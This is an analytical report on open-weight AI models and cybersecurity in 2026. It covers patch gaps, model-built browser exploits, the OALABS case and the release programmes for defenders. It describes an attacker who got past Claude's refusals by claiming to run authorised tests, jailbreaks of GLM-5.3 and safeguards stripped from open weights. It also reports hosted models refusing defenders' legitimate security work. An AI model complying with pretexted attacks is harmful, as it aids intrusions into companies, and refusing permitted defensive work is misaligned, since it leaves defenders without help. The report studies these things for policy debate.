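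How much the open model reduced the damage is less clear. Hugging Face estimates that GLM-5.2 saved days, but it has not compared the model's analysis with one done by hand. Hugging Face had also fixed the weakness that let the attackers in and replaced the affected machines, and it might have done both without a complete account of the attack. An older open model might also have been good enough, in which case the release of GLM-5.2 made little difference.

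Hugging Face was unusually well placed to switch models because it had the hardware and staff who run open models every day, which a hospital or town council would not have. It also has a commercial interest in openness, and its chief executive, Clem Delangue, used the incident to argue for broad access to AI. The company was more restrained in its own report, where it said the case was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models.

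One case also doesn't show how often refusals hinder defenders. The Batch's *Opus Outshines Even Fable, Inside the Hugging Face Hack* describes a similar experience with closed models. In Hacktron's *Open weight models vs frontier models*, a company that tests other firms' security complains that a hosted model sometimes stops working on a task without explanation. These accounts make it less likely that Hugging Face's problem was isolated, but nobody has counted how many defenders run into it.

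Closed models carried out the attack after their own developer had relaxed their safeguards. Keeping weights private would not have prevented it, although people sometimes cite it as a warning about open models. Without open models, Hugging Face would have had fewer ways to respond.

#### Would trusted access have been enough?

OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme lets approved defenders use its models for security work that it would otherwise restrict. Hugging Face joined only after the attack. If it had joined earlier, its staff could probably have used an OpenAI model when Anthropic's refused. Hugging Face was at first willing to send the logs to commercial services, so keeping the data private seems to have been a benefit but not a requirement.

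Trusted access would therefore probably have solved most of the problem in this case if approval had come in advance. An organisation that has never needed such help may not think to apply before an attack, and it cannot wait for approval while an intruder is moving through its network. Approval from one provider also doesn't oblige another to grant access. Trusted access to an outside service would not help organisations that cannot let credentials or customer records leave their own machines.

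Hugging Face advises other defenders to choose a capable model and have it ready on their own machines before an attack. Defenders who also have trusted access to the stronger closed models could use those first and keep the open one in reserve.

### Maintainers' time

A model that looks for flaws can produce reports much faster than maintainers can deal with them. Billions of devices use a program called curl to transfer data. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, said in July 2025 that about a fifth of the security reports curl had received that year were worthless AI-generated text, and that only about 5% of all the reports described a real flaw. Someone could generate a worthless report in a minute, but several volunteers might spend hours establishing that it was wrong. At the end of January 2026, curl stopped paying rewards for reported flaws, to give people less reason to send bad reports.

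In spring 2026, the complaints changed because models had improved. Stenberg said that there were fewer worthless reports, but that the many good ones took hours of each day. Willy Tarreau, who helps handle security reports for the Linux kernel, said that the kernel's security list had gone from two or three reports a week about two years earlier to five to ten a day. Most were now correct, and the team had to bring in more maintainers.

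Neither Stenberg nor Tarreau attributes the reports mainly to open models, and people can produce good and bad reports with a commercial chatbot. Open weights remove one possible control, because no provider can require users to check a finding before reporting it. Organisations that run large searches can still choose to check their findings first.

*Patch the Planet*, a programme OpenAI runs with Trail of Bits, is designed around this shortage of time. Engineers check what OpenAI's closed models find before telling maintainers, then help to write patches and tests. Trail of Bits counts 2,036 potential bugs reported in the programme, including some reports that reviewers closed. Even with the engineers' help, projects have accepted fixes for only 466 of these, about 23%, while another 213 fixes await a decision.

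Z.ai offers to scan maintainers' projects with a GLM model, which saves them the cost of running one themselves. But a project that already has unread reports of flaws needs someone to write and review fixes more than it needs new reports.

### The cost of running an open model

GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 each have about 753 billion parameters. At one byte per parameter, the weights alone take up about 753 gigabytes of memory. The version Hugging Face used stores most of them in half a byte each but still takes up nearly 400 gigabytes, far more than an ordinary computer has. noze describes a program that runs GLM-5.2 with about 25 gigabytes of memory by loading parts of the model from disk as it needs them. Loading from disk makes the model much slower, which may be acceptable for a routine scan but not during an attack.

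Smaller models are more practical. For *Beyond Fable*, the security consultancy SRLabs ran a Qwen model on a Mac laptop to examine a financial app and a voting app. With the right harness, the model produced about as many findings as Claude Opus 4.6, including some that the larger models had missed, and no source code left the laptop. The number of findings doesn't show how many were correct. SRLabs recommends pairing a local model with a stronger cloud model and having the local one handle the code, so that the cloud provider never sees it.

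A small organisation can also pay another company to run an open model. The organisation then needs no expensive hardware and can switch suppliers if one blocks a request. But its code and logs again go to an outside company, so it loses the privacy that made the open model attractive.

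## Do fixes reach users before attackers can exploit the flaws?

Finding a flaw protects nobody until someone writes a fix and users install it. In 2024, an outside audit found a flaw in PHP, the programming language behind many of the world's websites. PHP's developers left it unfixed because they had bigger concerns and couldn't agree on a solution, and because nobody could see how to exploit it in practice. In October 2026 it turned out to be one of the two flaws that make up PHP2Shell, which attackers were already exploiting when the fix came out, as Silcock recounts in *Is this the new cyber normal?* (2026).

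Publishing a fix also creates a danger, because anyone can compare the code before and after the change, and the difference points to the flaw. The patch gap is the time between a security fix becoming public and reaching users. In open-source projects, developers often add the fix to the public code days or weeks before they release an update that includes it. Users then take more time to install the update.

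Attackers used to need weeks to turn a fix into an exploit, because few people had the skill. People who updated promptly were usually safe before an exploit existed. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) gives examples of this delay. The WannaCry ransomware struck in 2017, 59 days after Microsoft released the relevant fix. The public exploit for Citrix Bleed, a 2023 flaw, took about two weeks. In a 2020 analysis by the security company Mandiant, 16 of 25 flaws took a month or more to exploit.

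### Attacks on six Firefox releases

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, tested whether an open model could work faster than that. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) gave GLM-5.3 the fixes that Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, had published but not yet shipped. The model had up to 48 hours for each attempt and only the information available when the targeted version came out.

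GLM-5.3 built a working attack on all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October 2026. Its fastest attempt took 12 hours. Opening a web page was enough to let the attacker read files on the user's computer, including saved passwords and the cookies that keep people logged in to websites. Updating would not have helped, because the attacks worked on the newest version available.

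Each successful attack cost about $1,000 in computing, but Epoch spent more than $100,000 on its Firefox research overall, including preliminary tests and a realistic offline environment. An attacker starting from nothing would face at least part of that larger cost, while one who obtained a finished setup would pay only the $1,000. The researchers described the task to the model as a security exercise, and neither Z.ai nor any other company providing access to GLM-5.3 refused or blocked it.

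The published fixes were not always enough. Every attack on the most recent versions also relied on a second flaw that nobody had made public, so the six successes are less independent of one another than they look. Epoch reported this flaw to Mozilla, which fixed it in Firefox 159.0 on 27 October, three days before Epoch published its results. The fix made Firefox somewhat safer and should make future attacks of this kind harder.

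Similar attacks on Google's Chrome browser failed, although Epoch spent around $100,000 on those too. Ament and colleagues don't consider this strong evidence that Chrome is safe, since better instructions or a more capable open model might succeed. They also say they make no claim about how open models will affect the overall balance between attackers and defenders. Their experiment measured only attacks, so it could not settle that question.

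### Tests by Anthropic and by governments

A closed model had done something similar a few months earlier. Xiao and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, gave several Claude models 18 security fixes for the part of Firefox that runs websites' code. Mythos Preview built working exploits for eight of the flaws. The first took under an hour, and all eight took about 12 hours. The fixes had been public for a median of 19 days before the updates containing them came out. Anthropic's public models did much worse, even with their safeguards turned off. Opus 4.8 built two exploits and Opus 4.6 built one. This test was easier than Epoch's because the models attacked one component by itself instead of the whole browser.

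Xiao and colleagues also tested Windows, whose source code is private. Mythos Preview worked from 21 fixes and built eight exploits that gave an ordinary user full control of the computer, at an average cost of about $2,000. Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 flaws as unlikely or less likely to be exploited. Mythos Preview could trigger 13 of those 14, though triggering a flaw is only a step towards an exploit. Organisations that use such ratings to decide which updates can wait may be delaying the wrong ones.

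In June, then, the model that could do this reliably was closed and had few users. GLM-5.2, which CAISI had rated level with Opus 4.6, was well behind it. Japan's AI Safety Institute found that GLM-5.3's ability to develop exploits was more than double its predecessor's, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超* (2026). Axios reported when GLM-5.3 was announced that Z.ai had specifically trained it to find flaws.

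Anthropic ran its own tests of GLM-5.3 in September. The model built exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview, according to Blog Donweb's *GLM-5.3: ¿tan peligroso como advirtió Anthropic?* (2026). Fasano and colleagues also bypassed the model's safeguards with simple techniques that worked between 64% and 100% of the time, but never on Claude models with their safeguards on. They conclude that GLM-5.3 significantly increases what malicious users can do, but acknowledge that it can also help defenders.

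Anthropic competes with Z.ai and sells closed models, so it benefits when customers and governments worry about open ones. But other organizations' findings support what it found about GLM-5.3's ability. On 17 September, CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model in cybersecurity. Irregular, a security research company, tested it on 13 simulated multi-stage attacks. GLM-5.3 completed three at least once, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). That was the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model, but it was still behind the leading closed models.

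The comparison of safeguards needs more caution because Anthropic was testing its own product against a rival's. It also matters less than it seems to, because someone with a model's weights can train the safeguards away. Even if Z.ai had been much more careful, it could only have made misuse slower and more expensive.

### How much earlier exploits matter

A simple model shows what attackers gain by working faster. Suppose that an update comes out on day 0, and that the share of users who still lack it on day t is

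e^(−t/τ)

where τ is the average time users take to install it. If τ is 14 days, an exploit that is ready on day 30 meets e^(−30/14), or 12%, of users unprotected. An exploit that is ready on day 1 meets 93%.

The average number of days a user spends exposed is the sum of the share of users still unprotected on each day after the exploit is ready. The last two rows of the table cover open-source software whose fix becomes public before the update comes out, on the assumption that an attacker needs one day to build an exploit from the fix.

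| Exploit ready | Users unprotected at that point | Average days exposed |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days after the update | 12% | 1.6 |
| 1 day after the update | 93% | 13 |
| 6 days before the update (fix public for a week) | 100% | 20 |
| 18 days before the update (fix public for 19 days) | 100% | 32 |

The 19-day wait in the last row is the median for the Firefox fixes that Xiao and colleagues studied. Firefox and Chrome now ship updates every week. In the model, cutting the wait from 19 days to seven reduces the average exposure from 32 days to 20. If users also installed updates twice as fast, the average would fall to 13 days. But developers could achieve a similar reduction by keeping each fix private until the update is ready, as Ament and colleagues recommend.

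These numbers only illustrate the effect, and some organisations update much faster. Windows Autopatch, a Microsoft service for managing companies' computers, takes about a week to offer an update to 90% of enrolled devices. If each device installed the update as soon as it was offered, τ would be about three days. Updating this fast would protect almost every device from an exploit on day 30, but 72% would still be vulnerable to one on day 1.

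The model also treats all users alike, but hospitals and factories often have equipment they can update only during planned shutdowns, or not at all. Even a small share of unprotected computers can be enough for an attacker. With τ at 14 days, 1.5% of computers would still have been unprotected when WannaCry struck on day 59, or 15 million if a billion computers had needed the fix.

Exposed users are not always harmed, because an attacker who has a Firefox exploit still has to get people to visit the page hosting it and then use what it steals without being noticed. Xiao and colleagues likewise point out that attackers have to find targets and avoid detection. However, writing the exploit used to be the part of an attack that required the rarest skill, and GLM-5.3 can now do it.

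### Black October

*GitLab Vulnerability Exploited One Day After Disclosure* (Arghire, 2026) reports that in September 2026 attackers began exploiting a flaw in GitLab, a platform where programmers store and review code, a day after the flaw was disclosed. *CISA warns hackers are exploiting this max severity GitLab flaw* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, gave government agencies three days to fix it. That is very fast for a large organisation but still slower than the attackers.

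So many serious flaws became public the following month that people started calling it "Black October". The most prominent was PHP2Shell, a pair of flaws in PHP that two security companies, Calif and Wiz, had found separately. Both companies were keeping the flaws secret until PHP's developers could release a fix on 22 October. On 20 October, someone posted on a discussion site that the flaws existed, and PHP's developers brought the release forward by a day. The post did not explain how the flaws worked, according to The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell* (2026).

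Some attackers knew about the flaws before the leak. Dowling notes in *PHP2Shell was exploited before the patch shipped* (2026) that Amazon's cloud business saw attempts to exploit PHP2Shell four days before the fix came out, and so about three days before the post. The attackers had either found the flaws independently or learned about them from one of the people keeping the secret. More information got out just before the release. The PHP Foundation, which funds PHP's development, complained that Calif had published a video of its exploit and that another company, Chainguard, had shipped fixed versions six hours early.

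The patch gap therefore explains little about the first attacks on PHP, which came before any fix was public, but it matters more for what happened next. The internet company Cloudflare blocked millions of attempts in the days after the release. On 20 October, 59% of the roughly 1.5 million internet-connected servers whose PHP version was visible were running versions too old to receive fixes from PHP's developers. Some of these may get a fix from another supplier, and it was not yet clear on 21 October whether the flaws affected the old versions. But if 59% of servers never got a fix, 64% of servers in the model above would still be vulnerable to an exploit that was ready on day 30, instead of 12%. Attackers would then gain much less from speed, because slower attackers would still have many targets.

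People who install an update promptly can still be exposed. GitLab had two flaws of the highest possible severity in October. Its fixes on 12 October did not cover the second, which needed another update ten days later, according to eSecurity Planet's *GitLab Patches Second 10.0 RCE Flaw in October, Forcing Another Security Update* (2026). An attacker used the first flaw against Alpine Linux, which makes a version of the Linux operating system, but accounts differ on how far the attacker got. Arghire's *Max-Severity GitLab Vulnerability Exploited Against Alpine Linux* (2026) reports that hackers exploited the flaw, while The Hacker News' *Attacker Tried to Exploit Alpine Linux's GitLab via CVSS 10.0 Flaw* (2026) describes an attempt. Alpine's team rebuilt the server and found that updating GitLab had not been enough, because the flaw was in a separate copy of Ruby, the language that GitLab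 uses.

It is hard to say how much damage all this did. Britain's government took 32 of its services offline over PHP2Shell, mostly as a precaution while staff installed the fix. Blocked attempts show attackers were interested, but not how often they succeeded. Silcock also describes sceptics who think people exaggerated the danger of PHP2Shell, partly because language models tend to produce exploits that work only under unrealistic assumptions.

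#### Did attackers use an open model?

Nobody has publicly traced the October attacks to an open model. The accounts of the attacks don't identify any model that the attackers used, and some attackers may not have used one. Calif and Wiz, working as defenders, found the PHP flaws with help from two closed models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

This evidence is weaker than it seems, because open models may have played a part in October without anyone being able to tell. Investigators can sometimes match an attack to a closed provider's records, but someone who runs GLM-5.3 on their own machines leaves no such records. An exploit also looks much the same whether a person, an open model or a closed one wrote it.

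### Which models do attackers use?

The clearest account of an attacker using AI involves closed models. In June 2026, researchers at the security company OALABS published an analysis of more than 1,000 sessions in which one man had used Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex to break into at least 14 companies. He had copied the agents onto someone else's server, and the server's owner found them, downloaded his entire working folder and gave it to the researchers.

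The attacker had little skill, according to Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026). He gave vague instructions such as "recon this", and Claude looked for weaknesses, wrote exploits and collected data. At one point he asked it to improve his CV, which contained his full name. Across all the sessions, Claude refused nine times and Codex once, mostly when he asked how to make money from the stolen data. He usually got what he wanted by claiming to be carrying out an authorised security test. The logs contain no evidence that he made any money.

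The attacker did not need open weights for any of this. According to OALABS's report, *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies*, he used Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2-Codex, which were both already old by June. Newer safeguards may be better, as Anthropic's September test suggests. But he also used Claude installations he had stolen from other people, so checking customers' identities might not have stopped him.

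The OALABS researchers themselves ran into several refusals when they asked Claude to help build a tool for analysing the attacker's logs. They argue that stricter refusals would hurt defenders more than attackers, who can switch to older or less restricted models. Hugging Face's staff ran into similar refusals a month later.

A larger collection of logs supports the view that attackers mainly use closed models. Cisco Talos, a security research group, gathered records that criminals had accidentally exposed. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) reports that the group found hackers of every skill level working with mostly closed models. But the records came from programs such as Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini, which people normally use with closed models, so criminals who ran an open model privately would be much less likely to appear. Both sets of logs also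 became public before GLM-5.3's weights did, so they can't show whether attackers have switched since.

### Acceleration or disaster?

Nathan Lambert, who writes the AI newsletter Interconnects, has made the best-known case that people exaggerate the danger of open models in cybersecurity. In *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, he accepted that the threat to computer systems was more tangible than earlier worries about open models, such as help with biological weapons. On 6 October, he wrote that GLM-5.3 had roughly the ability that had made Mythos Preview seem so dangerous in April, and that its weights had been public for more than a month, yet there was little public evidence that much had changed. He argued that if Mythos itself had leaked in April, attacks would have increased, but the result would have been "more like an acceleration than a step change in risk".

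Lambert was responding to alarming predictions. The podcast host Rob Wiblin had said in April that it would be "an actual disaster" if Mythos fell into the hands of criminals or hostile states. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz had predicted chaos, and Anthropic had warned that the consequences could be severe if such abilities spread. Lambert pointed out that these predictions could be checked, and he thought the evidence was going against them.

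Black October began in earnest about two weeks later. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026), published on 30 October, Lambert largely stood by the argument but admitted he was nervous about it. He had written that the world would have been "more or less fine", but now doubted that "fine" described an expensive and difficult period in which the whole industry has to change how it works with software. He still thought that people would manage. He noted that Epoch's Firefox exploit is only one step in an attack, and that the chaos had so far mostly affected people who run large digital services.

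The original argument is open to doubt because a quiet September is weak evidence of what would have happened in April. Defenders had been using Mythos Preview to find flaws for more than four months before GLM-5.3's weights came out, whereas a leak in April would have given attackers the same ability while those flaws were still there. A month is also a short time to judge by, because criminals need to learn how to use a new model and companies often discover a break-in long after it happened.

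Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, objects to the focus on exploits because criminal groups have many jobs to do, and few groups are held back by any single one. An open model that can run on private machines could help with most of those jobs, so that a few people could direct teams of agents through a series of break-ins. On this view, the harm would come as a gradual rise in ordinary crime, which people looking for one spectacular attack would miss. Lambert also expects a rise but disagrees with Saxe about how large it will be, and nobody has published the figures on attacks with open models that could settle the question.

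Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* accepts that criminals will use open models to hack people and that the damage may run to billions of dollars. But it argues that society can wait and see, because this kind of harm becomes visible as it grows. Waiting would be a mistake with a superintelligent AI planning to take control, because it would hide its intentions until it was too late to respond. This is a reasonable way to decide which risks need action in advance, but it works less well for any particular release, since nobody can take back GLM-5.3 once the damage is visible.

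A Lawfare column predicts that a Mythos-level model will eventually run on everyone's desk and says the effort to keep dangerous models from criminals can't be won. It argues that governments should put less effort into export bans and compulsory safeguards, and more into securing their own systems and those of companies. Xiao and colleagues recommend rewriting important software in languages that rule out whole classes of flaws, which would leave fewer fixes for attackers to study. The rewriting will take years, and until it is done, the people most at risk are those who can't install fixes quickly or whose software no longer gets them.

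## Does giving defenders access first work better than open release?

A developer can let selected defenders use a model before anyone else, and publish the weights later or not at all. This is the main alternative to open release, because it is also meant to help defenders but gives attackers less help.

### The staged release of GPT-2

OpenAI tried an early form of this with GPT-2. In February 2019, it published only the smallest of four versions, with 124 million parameters, because it feared that people would use the largest for fake news, impersonation and spam. It released the next two in May and August, and the largest, with 1.5 billion parameters, in November.

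The samples that OpenAI published in May let researchers study the largest model's writing without its weights. OpenAI's simplest detector, which used only the frequency of words and word pairs, was 88% accurate on text from the smallest model and 74% on text from the largest when word choice was unrestricted. The RoBERTa detector later raised accuracy on the largest model's text to about 95%. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's writing out of 10. The average score was 6.07 for the 355-million-parameter model, 6.72 for the next size up and 6.91 for the largest. The small difference between the two largest models made OpenAI more inclined to release the largest.

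OpenAI said in November that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. It considered 95% too low for a detector working alone and recommended combining detection with human judgement and information about who posted the text. It also acknowledged that the weights would help people both study detectors and evade them. Defenders had gained a research tool during the delay, but OpenAI did not think platforms could rely on it.

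The delay was also shorter in practice than OpenAI's schedule suggests. In August 2019, two researchers at Brown University published a model of the same size, which they had trained with roughly $50,000 of computing. Withholding a model can delay attackers only until someone else releases a similar one.

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not offer it to the public. Through Project Glasswing, it gave access to a group of launch partners and, as Anthropic said at the time, to more than 40 other organisations. The partners were mostly companies and foundations whose software many others depend on.

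Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the project's partners had found more than 10,000 flaws rated high or critical after about six weeks. Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs in its own systems, 400 of them high or critical. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 two versions earlier. But Anthropic's update gives no total for how many of the 10,000 flaws had been fixed.

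More is known about the open-source projects that Anthropic scans itself. The figures below cover flaws of every severity. The first row gives Anthropic's count, as reposted by Openwall (2026), a security project, on its mailing list. The second combines Anthropic's count of fixes with its public list of findings, as analysed in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026).

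| Date | Reported to maintainers | Fixed | Not known to be fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 May 2026 | 1,596 | 97 | 1,499 |
| Nearly five months after launch | About 2,500 | 421 | About 2,100 |
| 2 November 2026 | 5,087 | 629 | 4,458 |

Between May and November, Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day and maintainers fixed about three. At that pace, fixing the flaws still open in November would take more than three and a half years. The real backlog is probably smaller, because maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it and some of the reports are wrong. More than half of the 5,087 reports went to maintainers without an outside check, sometimes at the maintainers' request. But several maintainers had already asked Anthropic in the spring to slow down.

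#### How far to trust the counts

Garrity, who works for VulnCheck, a company that sells data about software flaws, found several problems with Anthropic's records. Anthropic reported 421 fixed flaws in its summary, but its public list showed only 202. Of the flaws that both Claude and a maintainer had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while maintainers gave only 51.3% those ratings. In 18 cases, the project had fixed the flaw before Anthropic reported it.

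Garrity also doubted Anthropic's claim that about 91% of the flaws it had checked were real, because maintainers had fixed fewer flaws than Anthropic had withdrawn. This objection is weaker because the 245 withdrawals made up about 9% of the list, which is roughly what a 91% success rate would produce.

Bruce Schneier, a security writer, complained that almost none of the flaws had been patched and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without details. He also denied, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, that Mythos finds flaws better than other models do. If he is right, early access to Mythos would give defenders little advantage, and defenders without access would lose little. Mozilla's experience suggests that Mythos did add something, although the company may also have searched harder the second time.

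#### Who could use it

In June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations from over 15 countries to Project Glasswing, including some in power, water and healthcare. It mainly chose organisations where it thought a major attack could affect more than 100 million people, and each had to meet its security requirements. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will probably need the most advanced tools. The roughly 200 partners were at most 0.1% of that number, but a fix by one large software maker can protect millions of people who have no access to the model.

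Some obvious candidates for early access had trouble getting it. Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (2026) describes the rollout within the US government as rocky at times, including for a key cybersecurity agency. Customers can also lose access. In June, the US Department of Commerce issued an order that led Anthropic to suspend two newer models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that the suspension lasted about three weeks. Defenders who already had a copy of GLM-5.2, which was openly released, could not have lost access this way.

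### OpenAI's Daybreak

OpenAI's programme for defenders, Daybreak, has several levels of access. OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026) recommends GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access for Cyber for most defenders. A more capable version, GPT-5.5-Cyber, refuses less often and is open only to people whose authorised work requires it and who accept stricter identity checks and monitoring. On ExploitGym, it turned known flaws into working exploits in 39.5% of tasks, compared with about 26% for ordinary GPT-5.5.

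In August, OpenAI added the model GPT-5.6-Cyber, again only for approved users, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model*. It also divided access for security companies into two tiers, Daybreak Blue for most defensive work and Daybreak Red for simulated attacks on a client's systems.

These companies include Accenture, IBM, CrowdStrike and Cloudflare. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) says the companies' customers do not get direct access to the models. A hospital with no AI specialists can therefore benefit through a security supplier, which makes this approach easier to extend than Glasswing's. But the hospital must be able to pay, and a defender that cannot share its data with an outside company gains nothing. OpenAI has also made agreements with Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Japan, South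 Korea and European Union bodies.

OpenAI's largest figures come from Codex Security, a tool that scans customers' code and proposes fixes. Between March and June, it scanned more than 30,000 codebases. Reviewers marked over 70,000 findings as fixed, and software classed another 500,000 as fixed. The smaller figure is better evidence because a person confirmed each fix, but OpenAI does not say how many of these flaws were serious. Anthropic's similar product, Claude Security, helped companies fix more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks using Opus 4.7, a publicly available model.

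Companies fix flaws found by these tools faster than volunteers fix the ones Anthropic reports, because companies are working on their own code and can pay people to fix it. In Patch the Planet, which uses paid engineers, maintainers had accepted fixes for about 23% of reported bugs. That is nearly twice the share in Anthropic's November figures, although the two programmes count reports differently. Paying for help with fixes may therefore matter more than providing a stronger model to find flaws.

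At least one fix clearly came just in time. While testing GPT-5.5's safety, OpenAI found a flaw in Firefox, and Mozilla fixed it two days before Pwn2Own Berlin, a contest that rewards people for breaking into software. Five of the six teams registered to attack Firefox then withdrew, and nobody broke into it. The withdrawals suggest that other people had found the same flaw or a similar one, so leaving it unfixed would have been risky even if every AI model had stayed private.

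### How far behind are open models?

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, calls the time before open models catch up "preparation time". In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated this time at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

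AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 cybersecurity tasks, ranging from ones a data analyst could do to ones that need more than ten years' experience. For each open model, AISI looked for a closed model with a similar average success rate and counted the months between their releases. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, released in February, so it was four months behind. DeepSeek V4-Pro was five months behind.

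The longer estimate comes from simulated attacks on company networks. In one, a model has to complete 32 steps across about 20 machines, which AISI thinks would take a human expert 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which came out almost seven months earlier. AISI considers this weaker evidence because it has fewer network simulations than separate tasks. A model may also have the necessary hacking skills but get stuck because it cannot keep track of a long plan.

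The Epoch Capabilities Index, from Epoch AI, combines results from many benchmarks into a single scale, so that models tested on different benchmarks can be compared. It estimates each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty, so that a model scores higher on a benchmark the further its capability exceeds the difficulty. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported that GLM-5.3 led the open models on a cybersecurity version of the index, with a score that the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier.

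The two estimates overlap, so they do not show that open models fell further behind between July and October. They also cover different models and tests. Converting scores into months makes small differences look large when closed models improve in jumps. Suppose the best closed model scores 50 in February and 70 in April, with no release in between. An open model released in August is four months behind if it scores 70, but six months behind if it scores 69.

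How far open models lag behind closed ones also depends on the skill. Epoch AI found that open models had lagged by an average of four months across all abilities since January 2026. In cybersecurity, open models were particularly weak at building exploits until recently. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that in July the US and UK institutes tested Kimi K3, a leading open model, on 41 exploit tasks. Kimi K3 never ran code of its choice on the target, while the best closed models, with their safeguards off, did so on an average of 20 tasks. But in Anthropic's September test, GLM-5.3 built almost as many exploits as Mythos Preview had.

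A four-month gap does not always give defenders a four-month head start. Opus 4.6 went on sale to everyone in February 2026, so attackers could try to get around its safeguards while defenders used it. But few people could use Mythos Preview before GLM-5.3's weights came out around the end of August. The first Glasswing partners had it for about 20 weeks before then, and those admitted in June had it for about 12.

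### Was that long enough to fix things?

Twenty weeks is enough time for an organisation that can act quickly. Maintainers take two weeks on average to fix a serious flaw that Mythos Preview finds. If users then take an average of 14 days to install the update, 88% have it within 30 days of its release. A flaw reported promptly in April could therefore have been fixed on most computers by June.

The usual rules for disclosing flaws allow much more time. Someone who finds a flaw normally keeps the details private for 90 days or, if a fix comes within that time, until about 45 days after the fix. If a fix arrived just before the 90 days ran out, the details could stay private until about day 135. GLM-5.3's weights came out around day 140, so following these rules could use up almost the whole head start, even for a flaw a partner found on the first day.

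By around the time GLM-5.3's weights came out, maintainers were known to have fixed only about one in six of the flaws reported in open-source projects. The programmer who blogs as jyn argues that installing fixes is now harder than writing them, partly because operators of critical systems may have to send staff to each site.

Defenders can also lose the head start they get from private preparation if someone else finds the flaw. OpenAI says it spent two months coordinating work on the PHP2Shell flaws with PHP's maintainers and security companies. This let companies such as Cloudflare prepare to block attacks before the flaws became public. But attackers were trying to exploit PHP2Shell before the fix came out.

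### Z.ai's two-week delay

On 14 August 2026, Z.ai announced a two-week delay in releasing GLM-5.3's weights. The delay gave selected security partners early use of the model in controlled environments. Z.ai said defenders needed "an open shield" and presented the release as a benefit to them, but Axios reports that it also acknowledged it would have no control over the model once the weights were public.

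Neither Z.ai nor its partners have published what the partners found or fixed during those two weeks. Z.ai's public register doesn't show this either, because most of the flaws in it date from before the delay. Writing one fix takes about two weeks, so even if a partner had found a flaw on the first day, users would have had almost no time to install the update before the delay ended.

The delay did not make the safeguards last either. According to jyn, by September an organisation called DealignAI had published a version of the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash that no longer refuses harmful requests. It runs on hardware costing roughly $5,000 to $15,000. Z.ai's delay therefore helped defenders much less than the months when only closed developers had a model as capable as Mythos Preview.

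### The dispute over restriction

Joshua Saxe, a security researcher, thinks that restricting powerful models mainly hurts defenders. In June, he complained that defenders could not use Mythos while attackers could run GLM-5.2 with no company monitoring them. Saxe (2026), in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, argues that defenders outnumber attackers, have more computing power and control the software under attack, so they gain more when everyone gets a strong model. He wants AI companies to offer their best cybersecurity models widely, with monitoring to catch abuse.

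He also wants American companies to publish more open models. He accepts that this would help some attackers, but thinks it would be worse for democracies to run much of their infrastructure on models that the Chinese government could influence. That argument is about who makes the open models people use, so the record of fixed flaws is not evidence for or against it.

The evidence supports Saxe's claim that restrictions keep out legitimate defenders. Anthropic's own estimate of how many defenders need access is about a thousand times the number it admitted, and closed models refused to help Hugging Face during an attack. But these problems do not show that developers should publish weights, because developers could instead approve more defenders in advance. The fixes that companies made with Claude Security and Codex Security also did not require open weights.

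The evidence gives less support to another of Saxe's claims, that attackers are unlikely to rely on closed models because companies monitor them. The criminals whose records leaked in 2026 mostly used closed models, though such records would tend not to include anyone running an open model privately.

Uren's Lawfare column *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (2026) calls restriction unwinnable. It also points out that a model often cannot distinguish authorised security work from crime without information about who is asking and why. This is a good argument against relying on refusals, but it also favours vetted access, because checking applicants gives the developer some of that information.

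People on the other side of the dispute stress that attackers can adapt faster than defenders. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, which works on AI risk, says that a ransomware group can change its tactics in a week but a hospital cannot. He is replying to Clem Delangue of Hugging Face, who says that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. The slow pace of fixes supports Papadatos, at least for organisations that cannot update quickly. Delangue's point applies best to defences that one company can install for many others, such as Cloudflare's blocking of attacks on PHP.

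AISI's main concern is that nobody can undo an open release, whereas Anthropic could start with about 50 organisations and admit more later. But delay can also cause irreversible harm. A maintainer who gets access in June instead of April has lost two months to find flaws, and an attacker may already have exploited one.

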